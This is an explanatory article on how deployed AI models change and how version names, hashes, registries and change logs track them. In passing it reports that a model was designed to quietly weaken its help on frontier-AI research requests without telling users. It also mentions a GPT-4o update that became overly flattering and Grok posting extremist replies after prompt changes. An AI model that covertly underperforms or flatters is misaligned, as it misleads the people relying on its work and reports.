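# Version records and change logs for deployed AI models

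## What changes when a deployed AI model is updated, and why records are kept

After releasing an AI model, developers continue to retrain it, rewrite the instructions that accompany it, adjust its settings and replace the software that runs it. Most people use these models over the internet, on a provider's computers, so a change takes effect for them whether or not they asked for it, often under the same product name. A version record identifies which version of a model was in service at a given time. A change log lists, by date, what the developer changed in each version and the known effects.

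Version records and change logs come from ordinary software engineering, where a program that depends on someone else's code usually specifies the version it uses, and its owner tests a new version before adopting it. AI models that run on a provider's servers don't follow this practice. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a proposal for how companies should handle updates to these models, providers change a model's weights, safety policies and serving equipment while the address that customers' programs call stays the same.

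Strictly, the model is its weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how it turns input into output. The deployed system that people use also includes the instructions, settings, serving software and surrounding application. A change to any part of this system can alter the answers.

### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a company offers a phone app that identifies a dog's breed from a photograph. The company has no model of its own, so the app sends the photograph and a question to a model provider through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and shows the user the response.

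The request includes a model name, which the provider's server matches to a model. The name may identify a snapshot, which is one fixed version, or it may be an alias, which the provider can point to a different snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in programs that use language models, gives gpt-4o as an alias and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 as a snapshot. When the provider moves an alias, the dog app gets a new model without any change to its code. OpenAI regularly moves the alias chat-latest to follow the model in ChatGPT, and its *Changelog* (2026) lists moves on 7 October and 24 November. A name can also keep working after its model is retired. When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, retired V4 Flash in September 2026, it temporarily sent requests for deepseek-v4-flash to the newer V4.1 Flash, according to its *Change Log* (2026).

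A deployed model's name refers to a set of weights. Further training produces new weights, and it can do so without changing the model's design. In July 2026, DeepSeek updated V4 Flash without changing the name customers used. The update kept the same architecture and size and redid only the post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a trained model behaves.

Every other layer can change while the weights stay the same. The server places a system prompt before the user's question, containing standing instructions from the operator such as "name the breed, and say so if the picture shows no dog". In its description of Codex, a coding agent, OpenAI explains that users supply the pieces and the server arranges them into the final prompt. Anthropic puts a system prompt at the start of every conversation in its Claude apps and updates it periodically, but those updates do not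 reach customers who call Claude through the API, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. The same weights can therefore behave differently in the apps and through the API. Even a sentence or two in the prompt can affect results. Anthropic reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that in April 2026 it withdrew a prompt instruction to keep messages short, four days after adding it to its coding product Claude Code, because coding quality had suffered.

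The request also needs settings. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word, and on some models an effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes its weights for anyone to download and run. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that when users noticed odd test scores, the company traced a significant portion of the cases to wrong settings of this kind. The company then fixed the temperature at 1.0 for the reasoning mode on its own service, but differences between its service and other companies' servers remained widespread.

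The server then joins the messages into one long string, following a template that comes with the model, and runs the weights on it. A mistake in this step can look like a fault in the model. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post from vLLM, describes running Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, with a test that counts valid calls to outside tools over about 4,000 requests. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid calls, but the first run on vLLM produced only 218. The software was leaving out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text when it should have replied. After Moonshot corrected the template, without changing the weights, the count rose to 971 (the post's table has 1,007). Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service has a component that blocks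 such calls, which vLLM lacked at the time.

Even a server with no faults introduces some variation. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. On a machine that keeps three significant figures, 1,000 plus 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports that the size of the batch can change the order of the sums. The difference is tiny, but when two candidate words are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes the same effect across different types and numbers of GPU, the chips that run most large models. Outputs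 could differ even when the weights, prompts and software versions were identical. Moving a service to newer chips therefore changes the deployed system, if only slightly.

Providers also surround the weights with a router that directs each request and safety classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises customers fixed weights for each model identifier, but it does not promise that the router and classifiers will stay the same. Anthropic says that if a stable model starts to behave differently, a change in this infrastructure is the most likely cause.

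Finally the answer goes back to the harness, the application code around a model that manages its context, tools and settings. For the dog app this may be a few dozen lines. For a coding agent it is a loop that, in OpenAI's account of Codex, coordinates the user, the model and the tools the model calls. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI changed a default in the harness it rents to developers, and the change applied to any developer who took no action. Compaction, which condenses a long conversation to make room for more, would now run in the background, and this could add to the text the customer pays for.

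*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes into three layers. The model layer covers the weights, including quantization, which stores them at lower precision to save memory. The system layer includes prompts, classifiers, tools and routing. The surface layer covers differences between products that nominally offer the same model, such as a chatbot and an API. A change at any layer is a silent update if it noticeably affects users and the provider does not disclose it. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current governance frameworks concentrate on the model layer, although many of the changes happen in the other two.

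### Regressions and data drift

An update can improve a system overall and still make it worse at something. A regression is a loss of performance, or a worsening of behaviour, that an update causes. Regressions are often hard to notice because they are confined to a slice, a subset of inputs that share a feature. The dog app might gain two points of accuracy on average while losing ten on black-and-white photographs. If few users send such photographs, the loss will barely affect the average. A slice defined by a feature of the people affected, such as the language they speak, is called a subgroup.

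Whether a change counts as a regression can depend on who is using the system. *Zeno* (Cabrera, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews with 18 people who built or ran machine-learning systems. One was the chief technology officer of a speech-training company that used Google's service to transcribe recordings. After an update, the service stopped detecting filler words such as "um". That is probably an improvement for someone dictating a letter, but the company needed those words to train speakers, so its team moved to Amazon's service.

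Data drift can look like a regression caused by an update, but it happens when the world changes and the system does not. If a new crossbreed becomes popular, the dog app will make more mistakes even though no layer of it has changed. The company can tell the two problems apart by keeping a fixed set of old photographs with known answers and retesting the app on them. If the app does worse on this set than before, something in the system has changed. If it does as well as before on the old set but worse on this month's photographs, the photographs have changed. Batching alone can alter an answer, so the comparison needs many photographs or repeated runs. Going back to an earlier version can undo a regression, but it will not help with a breed that the earlier version was not trained on either.

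The terminology is not settled. Abraham and Bucknall, like *Test Before You Deploy*, use "behavioral drift" for changes in a deployed model's behavior, including those that follow an update. This meaning is nearly the opposite of data drift. The distinction between updates and drift is even less clear for models that search the web. A provider that replaces its search engine has updated the system, while new pages appearing in the same search engine are closer to drift, but the user may see the same changed answer either way.

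### What the records are for

A dated change log helps engineers trace a fault to its cause. When complaints begin, they can look up what changed shortly before, then reverse each change in turn to see which one caused the problem. Overlapping changes make this harder. The Claude Code complaints of 2026 came from three changes that reached different users on different dates, and Anthropic at first found it difficult to distinguish the complaints from ordinary user feedback.

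The interviews in *Zeno* suggest that many teams lacked the records for this kind of work. All 18 practitioners updated their models as they gathered data, found better designs or discovered failures in use. Ten built special test sets to check for particular failures. The other eight did no such testing, but wanted to do more. Teams ran their evaluations inconsistently and with different tools, so Cabrera and colleagues found that the history of past performance was "often fragmented or lost", which made regressions hard to find. The sample was small and recruited through social media, personal contacts and referrals, and the interviews predate most of today's commercial language models. They show that the problem existed in businesses as different as finance and video streaming, but not how common it is now.

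Records also make it possible to roll back a model, or return users to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. To do this, a developer must keep the old weights together with the prompt, settings and template used with them, because running the old weights with newer versions of these creates a combination that perhaps nobody has tested. Users may want the older version even when the newer one scores higher. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek announced that it would soon answer all requests for its V4 Pro model with V4.1 Flash, citing tests by several parties that put the newer model ahead on performance, cost and speed. Users objected, and DeepSeek kept V4 Pro running.

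Anyone repeating an evaluation or a scientific result needs the same information. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, warns that a test's set-up and how the tester accesses the model both affect the score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the same model scored anywhere from 74 to 80 percent on one science test, depending on the configuration. For a rough comparison, DeepSeek's October 2026 upgrade of V4.1 Flash raised the model's score by just under six points on Humanity's Last Exam, a different and harder test. A tester who doesn't record the settings could mistake a change in them for an upgrade of that size.

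*LLM Code Smells* recommends recording a fixed model identifier with the other details of each run. The record should also include the date, because a model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed a bug that had been degrading their handling of images. It kept the same names and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. A researcher who tested the models on dog photographs on 23 September would have measured their performance before the fix.

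People who build on a model need warning before it changes or disappears. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public code on GitHub for edits that moved applications off retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models. An estimated 82 percent of these edits came after the shutdown date. In a sample of the late edits that two people read by hand, 40 percent were repairs to a live product, and 45 percent looked like planned changes and mentioned no failure. Edits tended to come earlier when notice was longer. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89 percent of the edits were late, compared with 13 percent after OpenAI's one-year notice for its Assistants API. Kim adds that leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, while most migrations only swap one name for another, and that this may also have encouraged people to plan.

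In 14 of the 180 genuine migrations in the hand-read sample, the application had hidden the failure from its users, for instance by showing an apologetic message or returning an empty result. One of these applications identified breeds, and when its model was missing, it labelled every animal a golden retriever.

The last reason for keeping records is to establish responsibility for harm. If someone is harmed after acting on a wrong answer about a medicine, an investigator will want to know which system produced it that day, and whether the developer's published safety tests apply to that system or to an earlier one. Abraham and Bucknall call this link a chain of custody, a term from the handling of evidence. Regulators and business customers increasingly treat published evaluations as evidence of how a system behaves, and the European Union's AI Act requires documentation and monitoring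 of general-purpose models. If nobody recorded which version was running, neither the developer nor the injured person can show whether the tests covered the version that gave the disputed answer.

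## How model versions are named, stored and traced

The model name in a request is usually the first clue to which version gave an answer, but how precisely it identifies that version depends on the provider.

Anthropic makes the most explicit promise of the three largest American providers. It keeps the weights and configuration behind each model ID fixed, and it releases any updated version under a new ID. Models from before the Claude 4.6 generation have a date in the name, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and a shorter alias, claude-sonnet-4-5, which points to the most recent snapshot. Anthropic dropped the date with 4.6, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot even though it looks like an alias. The promise doesn't cover the router, the classifiers, the older aliases or the sampling logic, which picks each next word from the probabilities that the weights produce. Anthropic also promised,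 in its October 2025 documentation *The next generation of Claude Models*, that snapshots with the same date were identical on every cloud platform.

Google has four types of name for its Gemini models. A stable name such as gemini-3.5-flash points to one model, which "usually" doesn't change. Google may retire a preview name with two weeks' notice, and it makes no promise of stability for experimental names. A "latest" name such as gemini-flash-latest is an alias, and Google emails customers two weeks before moving it. The new target can be a stable, preview or experimental release, so an application that uses the alias can switch from a stable model to a preview or experimental one without a change to its code. Google pointed gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, the day it released the model, according to a copy of its change log at Tech Dev Notes (2026).

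OpenAI has long put dates in its snapshot names, as in gpt-5-2025-08-07, but its change log lists recent models such as gpt-6-sol without dates. In 2023, OpenAI explained that customers can pin a version (keep using one snapshot) because a new model may do worse on some tasks even if it improves on most measures. A developer quotes this explanation in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. An undated name gives less protection because the model can change under the same name, as gpt-6-sol did in the image repair of September 2026.

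Each alias needs its own record of which snapshots it has pointed to and when. In another forum thread, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when gpt-4o began pointing to gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The reply contained a table of current pairings without dates. OpenAI gives the dates when it moves chat-latest to a new snapshot but doesn't name the snapshot, so a customer who preferred September's version can't ask for it by name.

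Product names identify a model version even less reliably. In May 2026, OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API but kept the name, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

### Hashes and fingerprints

Anyone who has a model's weight file can identify it by its hash instead of its name. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string. If the hash of the file on the server matches the hash in a test report, the server has the weights that the testers examined.

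A mismatch between file hashes is harder to interpret than a match, because saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash even though the model may behave exactly as before. A match also doesn't show whether anything outside the file, such as the system prompt or the template, has changed.

Customers of a hosted model never receive the model file, so they cannot compute its hash. Some interfaces instead return a fingerprint, a short code for the server configuration behind a response. In November 2023 OpenAI added a fingerprint field called system_fingerprint to its Chat Completions interface, and DeepSeek's interface has returned a field of the same name. OpenAI introduced the field together with a setting called seed, which is meant to make outputs repeatable. If outputs changed while the seed stayed the same, a new fingerprint pointed to a change on OpenAI's side. But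 the provider decides what the code covers. Customers cannot tell from a new fingerprint whether the provider replaced the weights or adjusted some serving software. An unchanged fingerprint does not prove that everything else stayed the same, so outsiders have to test the outputs to check.

### When another model answers

Sometimes the answer comes from a model the customer did not choose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Its safeguards can block a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and send it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that this happens in under 5 percent of sessions, and warns customers that they depend on safeguards they do not operate.

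According to Anthropic's help text, which Constellation Research quotes, the Claude apps by default rerun a blocked request on Opus 4.8, show a notice and label the answer with the model that produced it. The app then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. A log that stored only the user's original choice would attribute the Opus answers to the wrong model.

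Anthropic disclosed in the system card, a long technical description of the model, that Claude would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness on them without informing the user. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made this safeguard visible, so that flagged requests also fall back to Opus 4.8. Under the original policy, a researcher could have recorded the correct name and settings but measured a weakened model.

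Providers can also tighten a model's safeguards later without changing its name. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, a short news summary, reports that Fable 5 returned from a temporary suspension with stricter safeguards and scored about 10 points lower on one benchmark than in June. AInauten took the score from another website, so the summary is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

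### What a registry entry contains

A developer that trains its own models can record what the name leaves out. It does this in a model registry, a database with an entry for each version. Suppose the dog-app company stops renting a model and trains one itself. The entry for its fourteenth version might look like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | breeds-14, with the SHA-256 hash of the weight file | Confirm that the server runs the weights the company tested |
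| Parent version | breeds-13 | Find other models that may share a fault |
| Data | 212,000 photographs as they stood on 3 March, with a hash of the collection | Check whether the model ever saw a given breed |
| Code | Exact revision of the training program | Repeat the training |
| Settings | Number of passes through the photographs; image size and template in use | Rebuild the whole system, not only the weights |
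| Test results | 91 percent overall and 83 percent on black-and-white photographs, on test set 6 | Compare with breeds-13 |
| Approver | Name, date and known losses accepted | Establish who allowed the release, and on what evidence |
| Deployment dates | 5 percent of users from 10 March, everyone from 17 March | Connect a complaint to a version |

Some of these fields are easy to fill in badly. If the data field contains only a folder's address, the data it refers to changes whenever someone adds photographs to the folder. Test results should include the version of the test set, since scores may rise only because the company has switched to easier pictures. Deployment dates cannot identify which version prompted a complaint from 12 March, when breeds-13 and breeds-14 were both in service, so the company has to store the version identifier with every response.

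According to *MGit* (Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, 2024), the tools MLflow, ModelDB and DVC track the code, data and training settings behind a model and keep version identifiers, but they do not track how one model relates to another.

### Lineage graphs

Hao and colleagues built MGit to record these relationships in a lineage graph, a diagram in which each model is a point and lines connect related models. A provenance line runs from one model to another made from it, for example by further training. A versioning line runs from a model to its replacement. Both lines often connect the same two models, but if a company replaces an image classifier with a larger one trained from scratch, only a versioning line connects them. The new model contains none of the old weights, so it can't have inherited a fault through them.

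MGit can work out provenance by itself. It treats each model as a network of layers and computes a divergence score:

divergence = (connections to add or remove to turn A into B) ÷ (connections in A + connections in B)

If A and B have 50 connections each, and MGit would have to remove five and add five, the score is 10 ÷ 100, or 0.1. MGit computes one score from the structure and another that also uses the weights, then chooses the closest existing model as the parent. It placed 22 of 23 language models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, correctly. A person has to add the versioning lines, because the decision to replace one model with another isn't recorded in the weights.

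Keeping every version takes a lot of storage, which MGit reduces in two ways. It hashes each block of weights and stores only one copy of any block that several models share. When a block differs slightly from the parent model's, MGit can store just the difference, rounded to the nearest multiple of about 0.0002. Differences smaller than about 0.0001 become zero, and long runs of zeros compress well. Together these methods cut storage about sevenfold for a set of 60 image models and about twofold for the 23 models from Hugging Face.

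Most of that saving comes from the rounding. Hashing alone is exact, but it saved 5 percent or less on four of the five sets of models on which Hao and colleagues tried it. On the fifth set, ten models deliberately trained to share weights, it cut storage almost fivefold. The rounding matters if the archive is to serve as evidence, because a model rebuilt from rounded differences is not quite the one that users had. MGit rejects the compression if accuracy on the developer's tests falls too far, but the rebuilt weights can still fail to match the original hash, and the tests may miss changes in cases they do not cover.

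Hao and colleagues tested whether the graph helps people by giving two tasks to 20 computer science graduate students. Half used MGit and half used Hugging Face's standard programming library. In the debugging task, they had 15 minutes to search 91 models for eight that produced invalid numbers when loaded at lower precision. On average, MGit users found 5.3 and the others found 0.5. Related models shared the fault, so MGit users could follow the graph from one to the next, while the others had to sample at random.

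In the updating task, the students had to make a model more tolerant of typing errors, after seeing how to do this for its parent model. MGit users took 11.3 minutes on average and the others took 35.7. The true gap was larger, because six of the ten students without MGit had not finished after 40 minutes and Hao and colleagues counted them as taking 40. Both tasks depended on relationships that the standard library does not record, so the results reflect the value of having a lineage graph more than the work of maintaining one. MGit doesn't track changes in the training data.

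### Version histories on Hugging Face

On Hugging Face, each model has a public history of commits, or saved sets of changes to its files. Researchers analysed more than 680,000 commits from 100,000 models, along with 2,251 releases from 202 of those models. The commits followed a pattern of repeated refinement, while releases tended to combine significant updates, particularly to model outputs, sharing and documentation. Popular projects often started from a more mature state, with fewer early, foundational commits in their public history, so that history may leave out much of the work on those models.

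*Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71 percent of models had fewer than five commits. The average time between commits was 52.6 days but the median was 27 minutes, which suggests that many developers upload a model, correct it a few times the same day and then leave it alone.

Language models on Hugging Face rarely have a version number in their names. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined 52,227 models and found one in only 3,471 names, or 6.64 percent. In a sample of 384 names, they counted 148 different naming patterns. By comparing file hashes, they also found 524,419 changes to weight files, and they treat each change as a potential new version. This probably overcounts versions, since a large model can occupy several files and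 some changes may barely affect its behaviour. People who download a model by name usually get the latest files, and often neither the name nor the documentation shows that the weights have changed.

### Semantic versioning

Ajibode and colleagues want model developers to move towards semantic versioning, the convention behind software version numbers such as 2.4.1. A developer raises the first number, the major version, for a change that breaks programs written for the old version. They raise the second, the minor version, for new features that leave those programs working, and the third, the patch, for small repairs. An engineer can usually accept 2.4.2 without much thought but has to test 3.0.0 carefully.

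Some model names on Hugging Face include version numbers. Hugging Face has no rule about major and minor versions, so Ajibode and colleagues applied those labels themselves, calling v1 major and v1.2 minor. They found an average of 31 types of change in major versions and 10 in minor ones, but when they grouped the changes into nine categories, the differences were not statistically significant. They concluded that developers may be choosing the numbers arbitrarily, though the developers had not promised that the numbers would distinguish major changes from minor ones.

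It is harder to decide what counts as a breaking change. Part of a model's interface is documented, and anyone can check a change to that part against the documentation. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, for example, it told customers that the model does not support custom temperature values, so an application that sets the temperature has to be rewritten before it can switch. But no document lists the right response to every possible request, and users come to rely on whatever the model happens to do. The speech-training company in *Zeno* relied on transcripts that included "um". With enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, which software engineers call Hyrum's law. If every change that could disrupt a user counted as breaking, almost every retraining would be a major version, and users would learn very little from the number.

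A copy of OpenAI's API reference, *Backward compatibility*, classes changes in how a model responds to prompts as non-breaking. A prompt may work differently after a move from gpt-4o-2024-05-13 to gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and OpenAI advises customers to pin a version and run their own tests. Anthropic's newer model names have a major number and sometimes a minor one, but no patch number. Customers can tell from these names that they are getting different weights, but not whether their prompts will still work.

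A developer could instead define compatibility by tests. A minor version would have to pass every published test that the previous version passed. The version number would then have a meaning that outsiders could check, but only for the cases tested. If the dog app's tests included black-and-white photographs but no puppies, a version that failed on puppies would still count as compatible.

### Retirement and preservation

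Even a pinned version stops working when the provider retires it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets minimum notice periods of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic commits to at least 60 days' notice, according to *Anthropic models*. OpenAI's snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its name. Official shutdown dates also need checking. In summer 2026, OpenAI's list had two entries for gpt-4-1106-preview, one with a shutdown in March 2026 and the other in October.

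A request for a retired model typically returns an error on Google's cloud service, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*. The application may stop working, but its owner can find out why. DeepSeek instead redirects an old name to a newer model, which keeps applications running, but their owners may never notice the change.

Providers can keep a model's weights after they stop serving it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This lets Anthropic run an old version again, for example to investigate a complaint, but it doesn't give outsiders access. OpenAI may provide dedicated capacity to some developers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown date. When a developer has published the weights, anyone with a copy can keep running the version and use the hash to confirm that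 the copy matches the original.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without advance notice when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Some users protested because they had built their work around the model, and others because they had grown attached to its manner. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it each day.

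OpenAI followed a separate timetable in the API. On 17 February 2026 it removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias that followed the version in ChatGPT. It scheduled the oldest dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and by the summer of 2026 it had announced no shutdown date for the August and November 2024 snapshots. Both predate the changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's GPT-4o during 2025, so neither is the model that subscribers got back in August 2025.

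## What published change logs contain and leave out

A new version name can show customers that a model has changed, but to learn how it changed, they depend on the documents the developer chooses to publish.

### Model cards and Reward Reports

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page document called a model card. The card sets out the model's intended uses, limits and test results, with separate results for subgroups such as darker-skinned women. One field records the model's version and how it differs from earlier versions, so that readers can match a known bug to the right version. One of the paper's two sample cards is for a toxic-comment detector. It compares the detector's first and fifth versions on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", which the first version tended to misjudge.

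The developer decides how much detail to give. Mitchell and colleagues did not expect companies to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques in model cards, and a single line is enough to fill a card's version field. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that about 67 percent of models on Hugging Face had a card and that the median card was about 238 words long.

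Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a new model card for each version would still leave too much out. Some deployed systems learn from data they helped create. If a predictive policing system sends more patrols to districts with many recorded arrests, for example, the patrols record more arrests there, and the next version learns from those records. Model cards also leave out why the designers chose the objective and what evidence would change their minds.

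Gilbert and colleagues proposed the Reward Report, a document that a developer revises throughout a system's life. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system is trained to earn a high score, called the reward. The report's maintenance section sets a schedule for revisions and lists events that should prompt an earlier one, such as a safety metric crossing a threshold. It also contains a change log with the date of each update, the reason for it and what the developer has learned from running the system. Gilbert and colleagues call this log the key difference between Reward Reports and other machine learning documentation.

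"Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" includes a sample report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 to learn from its conversations with the public. The report raises questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make Meta take it offline and who could veto its operation. If a developer answers such questions before release, readers can later check whether the developer kept to those answers.

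### Where developers publish changes now

Large developers now spread information about model changes over several documents. Release notes and API change logs consist of short dated entries. A major model usually gets an announcement and a system card, and a smaller update may get an addendum to an existing card.

Announcements concentrate on improvements. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, has sections on professional work, computer use, coding, cybersecurity, safety and price, but none on tasks where the new models do worse. An addendum may contain test results that outsiders can't interpret. Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 addendum reported scores on OpenAI's internal "Production Benchmarks" but explained little about them beyond category names such as "extremism" and "mental health". Readers can see whether a score rose or fell, but they can't repeat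 the test or judge whether it resembles their own use.

Documents can also be unclear about which model they describe. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave ChatGPT's Chat tab a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for use there. Readers of a test result for GPT-6.2 Sol have to check whether it applies to the tuned version.

### What the entries contain

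OpenAI's API change log has 19 entries for October 2026. Most of them announce new models, features, prices or account settings. Only the 7 October entry records that OpenAI switched an existing name, chat-latest, to a different model. It doesn't describe how the new model's answers differ from the old one's, and its wording is almost the same as in the entries for 24 June and 6 August.

The log is much more exact about changes to the programming interface. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it listed the settings that the model does not support, including log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each word. It also told customers that calls to outside tools would require a different interface. A programmer can act on each of these points. Entries about a model's behaviour are usually vaguer, as these six from the API change log and OpenAI's model release notes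 show:

| Date | What changed | Effect described | Loss disclosed | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2025 | An o4-mini snapshot meant to improve the length of answers | More content flags in automated monitoring | Yes, without a figure | OpenAI withdrew the snapshot |
| 7 June 2025 | Advanced Voice in ChatGPT | More natural speech | Occasional drops in audio quality, more noticeable with some voices | None |
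| 22 January 2026 | System prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's personality | More conversational tone | None | Users can choose another style |
| 4 February 2026 | Thinking time in GPT-5.2 Thinking | Faster answers on some settings | OpenAI had lowered the Extended setting by mistake | OpenAI restored the Extended setting |
| 25 September 2026 | Image encoding in GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Better results on visual tasks | A bug had degraded image understanding, no figure | None |
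| 7 October 2026 | Snapshot behind chat-latest | None | None | None |

All six entries have a date, and most identify the layer that changed. None has test scores for the old and new versions or results for different groups of people. Four disclose a loss, but three of those announce its repair or reversal. Only the voice entry warned users about a loss in an update that OpenAI was keeping. These are selected entries, so they can't show how often OpenAI discloses losses. The voice entry does show that a developer can publish a useful warning in two sentences.

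A log can also omit the original change. The release notes have no entry for the deployment of the o4-mini snapshot, so readers learned of the update only when OpenAI withdrew it. The February 2026 entry is better in this respect because it dates each change separately and distinguishes the reductions OpenAI intended from the one it did not. Users who had chosen Extended thinking for difficult questions received less of it from 10 January to 4 February, though the entry doesn't specify how much less.

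Sometimes a change of model appears inside an entry about something else. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* for 26 October 2026 introduce GPT-6.1 Terra and add that some paying users may see it instead of GPT-6.1 Sol in a default preset. The entry doesn't compare the two models on any task.

Other developers have been more specific on some of these points. DeepSeek said that its July 2026 update of V4 Flash redid only the post-training, and it published a benchmark gain for its October upgrade of V4.1 Flash. When Google moved gemini-flash-latest to another model, it named that model, so customers can request it directly. Anthropic disclosed the date, purpose, harm and reversal of its Claude Code prompt change, but only after users had complained.

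### Published system prompts

A system prompt is ordinary text, so anyone with two versions can compare them line by line. A developer that publishes every version therefore provides an exact change log for the prompt. Anthropic began doing this for its Claude apps in August 2024, with dated prompts arranged by model. Readers can see which sentences Anthropic added or removed, though they often have to guess why. By contrast, OpenAI's January 2026 entry on GPT-5.2 Instant explained the purpose of the new personality prompt but did not include its text.

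xAI, the developer of Grok, started publishing its prompts after an incident. On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on the social network X began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI explained that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation and had bypassed its review process. It promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and it put Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could see each change. Publication alone might not have exposed the change in May, because a person who alters the live prompt can leave the public copy as it was.

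In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later attributed the posts to an update in the code that ran before the bot, which for 16 hours added old instructions to the prompt, including one to reflect the tone of the post that Grok was answering. The underlying model had not changed. Many observers had blamed a line in the published prompt that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI had removed that line. People who read only the prompt file on GitHub could not have found the cause xAI described, because the server's software had added instructions that were not in the file. A log of the assembled prompts would have recorded them.

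Even a complete prompt may not explain an answer. Also in July 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said on the subject. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should do this because it knew who made it. xAI responded by changing the prompt, and the published text shows that change, but the behaviour had come from the weights.

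### What the Transparency Index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 the year before to about 41, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the researchers had made the questions stricter and replaced more than half of them.

All 13 companies received the point for publishing a change log, but Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not disclose a versioning protocol, meaning rules for how they number and retire models. Without one, Wan and colleagues warn, customers may struggle to understand what changed in a new release or to make sure they are using the right version. This makes the log less useful, because customers may not know which entries apply to the model they are calling.

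*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave a company a point for its change log if the log described each change in a way technical readers could understand. The index did not require test results or a list of losses, so a company could earn the point while announcing every improvement and omitting every regression. The 2025 edition has separate questions about testing, and the companies did much worse on them. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests. To compare two versions of the other companies' models, outsiders have to design their own tests.

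A company also earns a point on the index if it publishes the default system prompt for at least one of its products, even if it sells several products with different prompts. This question is in a group of four, and AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM earned every point in that group.

Few studies track what developers disclose from one release to the next. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) does so for 41 model entries from 17 families, using 24 of the index's questions. It covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and not the later stages that shape a model's behaviour, so it would exclude DeepSeek's July update of V4 Flash.

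### Mollick's proposal for task-level change logs

Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, argued on X in April 2026 that laboratories should publish a change log with each model release, showing what had improved or worsened on each task (gentic.news, *Ethan Mollick Proposes AI Model 'Changelog' for Task-Level Performance Tracking*, 2026). He had already complained that a model's name conveys little. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), he pointed out that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best available AI and sometimes one of the worst, even within a single conversation.

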